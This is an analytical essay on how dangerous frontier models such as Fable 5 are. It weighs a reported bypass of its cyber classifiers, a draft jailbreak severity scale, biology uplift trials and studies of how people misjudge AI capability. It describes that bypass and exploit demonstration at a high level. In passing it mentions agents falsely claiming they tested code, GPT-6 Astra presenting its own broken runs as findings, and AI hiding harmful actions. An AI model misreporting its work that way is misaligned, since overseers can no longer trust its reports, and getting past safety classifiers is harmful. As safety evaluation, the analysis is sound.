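Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos.

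According to Anthropic, a bypass can succeed without exposing anything very dangerous. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who bypasses the classifiers may therefore have obtained only an answer to one of these probably harmless requests. In Anthropic's view, every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor in this way.

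The exploit demonstration fits this explanation less well. In a later description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities its classifiers should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce was probably of little use to a serious attacker, but by Anthropic's own categories it looks like more than routine defensive work. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

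Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that the behaviour wasn't a bypass. She also explains that the researchers had used published flaws and new ones they had planted, so on her account the report didn't show Fable 5 discovering a previously unknown flaw. The work was still dual use, because an attacker could potentially use the same process to spot flaws, as Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune.

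About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's weaker models and Chinese models could do similar code reviews. Moussouris, who signed the letter, says the other signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, so the letter is mainly evidence of what they had seen other models do. It also claims more than Anthropic does, since Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, which suggests that Anthropic is right.

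Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This judgement is public only through Anthropic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes it to the company. If accurate, it is striking because CAISI belongs to the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls. But it is about how hard the safeguards are to get past in general. Anthropic doesn't report what CAISI thought of the particular flaws and exploit in the Amazon report, or whether CAISI repeated the tests on weaker models.

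### Four criteria for severity

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a bypass on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level. They can raise the level if it seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

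Capability gain is how much the bypass helps an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. Output that speeds up experts scores high, while output full of false alarms scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the real flaws. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets a rating of CJS-0.

Going by Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would score zero here. But Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model needed, how much help it had or how many false alarms it raised. These details can greatly change the result, as they did in Semgrep's tests, where public models did much better when shown only the relevant function. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers also tried Mythos and Opus, so their report, which neither Amazon nor the government has published, may contain part of the missing comparison.

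Breadth measures how many targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique scores zero if it works on only one flaw and high if it unlocks hacking tasks in general. Amazon's technique worked on several flaws, so its score should be above zero, but Anthropic calls it narrow. The official account in Fox Business implies the highest score. Moussouris's description supports Anthropic's view, but the public can't check how many kinds of flaw or attack the researchers tried.

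Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn knowledge of the technique into a working attack. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, which suggests a high score. Moussouris describes a manual process of several steps for turning the model's answers into scripts, which suggests a lower one, but Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 itself produced the demonstration code. Nobody has shown that the technique led to an attack on a real system. A source at Anthropic told Reuters that the maintainers had already repaired the flaws. If so, an exploit would work only against people who hadn't updated their software.

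Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A secret method that took months of specialist work scores zero, and a public one gets the maximum score. This score can change quickly. Only a few organisations had the report when the government issued its order, but by 15 June the press had described the method. Since July the new classifier has made that knowledge much less useful.

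The last three criteria could produce a fairly high total, but they count only if the capability gain is above zero. The rating under this draft therefore depends on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute and had an interest in rules that would rate the Amazon finding as harmless. The rule isn't unreasonable, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm, but Anthropic's interest is a good reason for someone else to run the comparison.

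### Choosing what to compare it with

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, to show how much the severity of a bypass depends on what other tools can do. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards in December 2021 and the model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the bypass would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

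How serious the Amazon finding looks depends on the baseline. The bypass gave users something they couldn't get from Fable 5 with its safeguards working, but apparently nothing they couldn't already get from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. It might have helped a beginner a good deal compared with working without AI, but nobody has published a test of that.

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, its results didn't surpass that bar either. The official's position makes more sense if the concern was what else people might have done with the bypass. An attacker who gets past a stronger model's safeguards may be able to use it for harder tasks, and the first few results show only the minimum that the technique makes possible.

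Anthropic's published tests don't rule this out. If every flaw in a test is easy, weak and strong models will both find them all, and the test can't show whether the strong model would have found harder ones. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found none of them even with the bypass, that would be good evidence that the safeguards still blocked its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic may have run a test like this before concluding that nothing unique to Mythos was exposed, but it has published only the comparison on the flaws in the report.

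The weaker models may also be more capable than their test results suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 with the bypass finds 60 flaws out of 100 and an older model finds 20 in a quick test, so the bypass seems to add 40. With a better scaffold and a larger token budget, the older model then finds 55, so the bypass adds only 5. This greatly weakens the case for withdrawing Fable 5, but it doesn't make attackers less dangerous, because anyone with the older model and a good setup could already find 55 flaws.

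An ability can be harmful even when the capability gain is zero. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He was arguing against the controls, since taking Fable 5 away wouldn't stop such attacks. His demonstration also supports Jassy's concern about advanced models in general.

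Comparing each model only with its newest rivals can hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten successive releases each give attackers a little more help, each may score close to zero, even though attackers end up with far more help than they started with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would reveal the increase. But it would also make almost every new model look alarming, including models whose withdrawal would achieve nothing.

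The right baseline depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to withdraw one model should compare it with what attackers would still have afterwards. In June 2026 that included Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic couldn't affect. If it is instead deciding how urgently hospitals and banks need better defences, it should compare today's models with what attackers had when the current defences were built. By that second standard, the flaws in the Amazon report could matter even if Fable 5 added nothing, because so many other models could find them too.

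## Why do experienced users misjudge what a model can do?

The security professionals who signed the open letter about Fable 5 relied largely on what they had seen other models do. Such experience is useful, but it can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model. Most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary questions, gambles and programming work, so applying it to dangerous capabilities takes some care.

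### Judging a model like a person

A colleague who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. Abilities go together in people, so one answer is a fair guide to many others. Abilities go together less reliably in language models, but people seem to judge models in much the same way as they judge each other.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

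Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead anyone to revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise. BERT predicted that people revise their estimates 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, few people would trust a model with chemistry because it had answered a basic question about colour correctly, but many would doubt its chemistry if it got that question wrong.

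People also expect too much of a model when it has succeeded at something else. After seeing Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly, participants became more confident that it could do a plain arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also solved one puzzle about who was playing where on a football team, but failed another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose two models are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But the first model's user asks only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers, while someone who has seen the second do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too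 and get wrong answers.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They scored each model by how well people's confidence matched its answers:

score = average of [y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a person's estimate of the chance that it answers correctly. The constant α sets how much distrusting a wrong answer matters relative to trusting a right one. With α at 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst (0.466). With α at 99, which suits someone who uses a model only when they are 99% sure it is right, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379).

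The table does show a reversal, but a very small one. When α is 99, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. People therefore gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. Vafa and colleagues estimated this from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT in place of people, so the one-point gap may be partly chance. The direction makes sense because people see a stronger model get more of the first questions right, so they trust it more on the ones it will fail. But the safer conclusion is that GPT-4's much greater ability didn't make its failures easier to foresee.

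The researchers didn't choose participants for their experience with AI, and showed them a single answer from an unnamed model. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The study recorded whether answers were right but not whether they were fluent, so it doesn't show how much fluency alone impresses people. Someone who has used a model every day for a year has presumably learned where it fails in their own field. But a programmer with that experience doesn't know where it fails in biology, and to judge whether it could help make a pathogen, they have to extrapolate from programming, much as the participants did from one answer.

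### Learning about rare events

Even people with plenty of experience may give too little weight to rare events. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students in Israel chose between gambles. In one problem, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

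One group of students read these odds. Another group saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for real money. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

The same thing happened with gains. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who pressed the buttons. Those who pressed the buttons typically tried the risky one only seven times, and 18 of the 25 never saw the 32. Students also gave more weight to recent results. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This also makes people neglect rare events, because they are unlikely to have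 happened recently.

In 2006, Fox and Hadar objected that small samples could explain the result. A student who presses a button seven times and never loses 32 points has seen no sign that the loss is possible, so the student isn't taking a known risk too lightly.

Barron, who had also worked on the original experiment, and Ursino tried to rule out this explanation in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). Students in Boston looked at every ball in two boxes of 100 balls, one at a time, with pencil and paper to keep count. Each ball carried a sum of money, and the students then chose a box to draw one ball from for real money. In the risky box, only 10 or 20 of the balls carried a prize. The researchers had first adjusted the amounts so that each student should find the two boxes about equally attractive. Only 38% chose the risky box, compared with 56% of students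 who had read the odds instead.

In a second experiment, people overestimated how often the rare event occurred, yet they still chose as though it were unlikely. Barron and Ursino concluded that small samples are enough to produce the effect but aren't necessary for it. In their first experiment, they used written odds to find each student's point of indifference, and they acknowledge that this point may have been slightly off for students who then learned by drawing balls.

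The participants in these experiments weren't judging AI systems, so applying the results to AI is an inference. It seems reasonable for events that are rare in ordinary use, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. An engineer who has run agents for months without an accident may take fewer precautions than the known accident rate justifies. Someone who has only read about the accidents may take too many, because people tend to give too much weight to rare events they learn about from descriptions. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference between experience and description explains why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, while few doctors have ever seen it happen.

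If small samples are the whole explanation, showing the engineer the accident figures should be enough to correct the misjudgment. But if Barron and Ursino are right, the engineer might accept the figures and still act as though accidents were rarer than the figures show.

The comparison with gambling fits dangerous capabilities less well. The students were at least pressing the button that could lose them 32 points, but someone who only asks for recipes never gives the model a chance to attack a network.

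### Developers who felt faster than they were

People can also misjudge work they do every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

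The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate than the developers'.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
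| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impression with. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said this took less effort, which might have made the work feel faster, but the evidence on this was unclear.

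Lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using it. But the developers had known their code for five years on average, and their projects had more than a million lines. The researchers warn against assuming the same result for a new project or unfamiliar code.

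The trial also measured time saved, which is different from capability. In early tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects but left out documentation or important tests. A developer could therefore be right that the model could write the code but wrong that using it saved time. Similarly, someone might correctly report that a model can do part of a dangerous task and still greatly overestimate its uplift.

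METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for this reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

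The measured times now pointed towards a speed-up, although both ranges included no change. METR (2026) thinks AI probably did make developers faster by early 2026, and that its figures understate the effect because the missing tasks were those where AI would have helped most. That assumes developers can tell which tasks those are, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. But one participant described avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20, and it would be hard to be mistaken about a difference that large.

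Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The follow-up doesn't overturn the finding that developers misjudged the effect, because METR didn't report how much faster the second group felt they worked. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people.

Meanwhile, the speedups people report have grown much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, a better measure of what employers care about, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered.

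METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked at the seven people who put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

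A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on that task, but the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

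### How impressions age

Even an accurate impression of what AI can do can become outdated within months. Someone who last seriously tried a model a year ago has to estimate how much AI has improved since then. Forecasters who deliberately estimated this kind of progress mostly underestimated it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

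The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers, who presumably knew far more about the technology than most daily users, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

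Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He also misread small improvements. On the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A user who tries a task every few months would hardly notice the first step, because the model still fails nearly every time.

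AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction. According to Todd, their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate for the next six to 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, but that understates the error for anything that took 18 months, three times as long as predicted. The leaders could see unreleased models, and they had a commercial reason to sound confident. Their record is a reason to take their predictions seriously, but it doesn't show that they were better than others at judging the same evidence.

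Forecasters haven't underestimated AI in every area. Most expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. His own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception, and the largest error, was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. One benchmark can't show that people generally underestimate dangerous skills more than others.

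Everyday users, unlike forecasters, may also stop asking a model for help with a kind of task after a bad result, and then never find out that a later version can do it. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A person with a good impression keeps using the model and soon discovers its mistakes, so bad impressions tend to last longer than good ones.

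### Does familiarity lower concern?

The experiments on rare events suggest that long, uneventful use could make people worry less about AI. But heavy users also see more of what the best models can do, which could make them worry more.

A survey of 111 AI experts seems at first to address this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoid being switched off. Only 21% of those surveyed knew the theory well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

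However, Field measured familiarity with concepts, not how much the experts used AI models. A researcher could know the theory well but rarely use a chatbot, or use coding agents all day without ever having come across the term. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. That is a little closer to practical experience, but the questions covered topics such as logistic regression rather than language models.

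The link with safety concepts is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Other comparisons look more striking. For example, 15% of experts who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

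Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But concern could just as plausibly lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to be concerned because of the work they chose. When Field had the experts read a short passage, usually one warning about advanced technology, their views barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that more information would have worried the sceptics. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

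Surveys that measure AI use have mostly covered topics other than danger. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, opinions of what current AI can do varied with experience. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or who used Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains in the value of their work, though people who gain more also have good reason to use AI more. METR also asked respondents about times when an AI had done something harmful and tried to hide it. Comparing those answers with how much each person uses AI would be more relevant here, but METR hadn't analysed those answers when it published the results.

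## When does a model look more dangerous than it is?

People who work with agents all day have good reason to doubt alarming reports about AI. They have watched a model delete the wrong file, or report that it had tested code it never ran. A model that makes mistakes like these in ordinary office work seems unlikely to manage an attack that takes dozens of correct steps.

For some kinds of harm, those daily failures are good evidence, but they are much weaker evidence where a model can detect that a step has failed and try again.

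### What 95% reliability means over 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 40 steps, it is about 13%. A user who saw one mistake in twenty small requests might well call the model reliable, but it would still fail most long tasks.

The usual reply is that agents can check their work. Say the model gets a step right with probability p, notices a fraction d of its failures, and has one more try at each failure it notices. Its chance of getting past a step is then

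p + (1 − p) × d × p

and its chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself once for every step. With p at 95% and 20 steps, the results vary a great deal:

| What happens when a step fails | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| The model never notices | 36% |
| It notices half its failures and retries once | 59% |
| It notices every failure and retries once | 95% |
| The same, but five of the steps allow only one try | 75% |

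Starting again from scratch also helps. Three independent attempts, each with a 36% chance, give a 74% chance of at least one success.

Some mistakes can't be undone, though, such as contaminating cells that took two weeks to grow or setting off a network alarm. If mistakes at every step were irreversible, the model would be back at 36% however good it was at noticing errors. Retrying also doesn't help when the model can't do a step at all. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure there is little evidence of how it would handle the industrial equipment behind them.

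Everyday experience makes it hard to estimate p for a dangerous task. Many of the errors that users see come from vague requests, or from work where the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. But an agent trying a stolen password finds out within seconds whether it works. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network in three of ten runs, which would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step, including retries, if every step were equally hard.

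In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Rob Bowley used the same results to argue for calm, comparing the model's cost with that of a penetration tester, an expert whom companies pay to break into their own systems. Extrapolating from AISI's costs for an older model, Bowley estimated that one Mythos Preview run would cost about $880. Since seven in ten runs failed, each success would cost $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert who charged $125 to $190 an hour and needed 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625.

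AISI's newer estimate of 20 hours raises the cost of hiring the expert to between $2,500 and $3,800, so the expert is no longer cheaper. Bowley also assumes that the expert would succeed every time. The comparison was soon out of date too, because by December GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a harder network in every run at a median cost of $168. Bowley's point about variation is stronger. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst, so anyone who hears only about the best run will overestimate what an attacker would normally get.

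### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known sceptical account of AI's effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still transform society. But they expect the transformation to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work.

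Unreliability is one reason a model can look more dangerous than it is. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists a "capability-reliability gap" among the reasons why testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. He also points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *At a glance*, a list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, includes their February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser, which tries to quantify the gap. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), the paper advises developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

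In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational change, so they don't accept that dangerous uses of AI will also arrive slowly. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover from them.

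Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such programs have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that an attacker who has the information still needs other things, such as materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to obtain, for example through better screening of synthetic DNA orders, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

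They don't promise that this will go smoothly. They recall when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they expect real risks to schools, hospitals and power grids. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, they think restricting access would delay the risks only briefly.

Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are different because new abilities can surprise even the developers. Mythos Preview gives his view some support, since Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train the model to write exploits. Such a surprise leaves defenders less time to prepare, but it doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders gain more once both have the ability, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor think matters.

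In their more recent writing, they give the technology more credit than many sceptics do. In July, Narayanan (2026) maintained in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see "a growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had the best agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This is early evidence from two case studies, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models and scaffolds.

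If they are right about the chasm, that is little reason to worry less about hacking, where success is easy to verify. Feedback is slower and less clear in laboratory biology, where an experiment may take days to fail and the failure often doesn't reveal its cause.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the original essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without also making sure the systems share their aims. The disagreement about speed is important for employment forecasts but matters much less for misuse, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption there.

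### Similar benchmark scores, different results at work

High benchmark scores can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference by giving models jobs its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could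 do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so the index alone gave no reason to expect a difference between them. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

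The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A person planning something complicated and harmful with a model's help would run into the same weaknesses, especially if they couldn't judge the plan themselves.

But an employer's standard is a poor measure of danger for tasks whose results an attacker can check, because an exploit doesn't have to be tidy or work the first time. A model that can't replace an employee can still do one part of the job acceptably most of the time. Epoch removed one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In an attack, the part a model can do may be the part an attacker needs help with.

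### When a frightening answer is wrong

Suppose someone with no training in biology asks a model about a dangerous procedure and gets a fluent, detailed answer. They can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so instructions that wouldn't work can frighten them as much as ones that would.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices judged their own answers to difficult biology questions. When novices said they were 100% confident, those using AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. AI therefore made their confidence slightly more reliable, but most of the answers they felt certain about were still wrong.

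When someone gets an answer despite a model's safeguards, it shows that the safeguards didn't stop the model from answering, but the answer may be incomplete or false. If the model refused at first, the information can also seem more valuable than it is, because people assume that a company would hide only something that works. In the dispute over Fable 5, the public evidence suggests that the researchers got little that weaker models couldn't have given them.

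Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants using AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that these measures barely hinder misuse. The figure is worrying as evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A participant who got a confident wrong answer would have had no difficulty with safeguards to report.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

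Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology. Both used models from around mid-2025 and compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biological risks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one programming task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

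AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

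Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. Some participants apparently overruled correct answers or didn't know what to ask, so anyone watching them would have underestimated the models.

Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

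The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The main measure of success was completing three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
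|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions and computer tasks | Completing all three central tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, so the last column doesn't show that AI made people worse. One or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. At that success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

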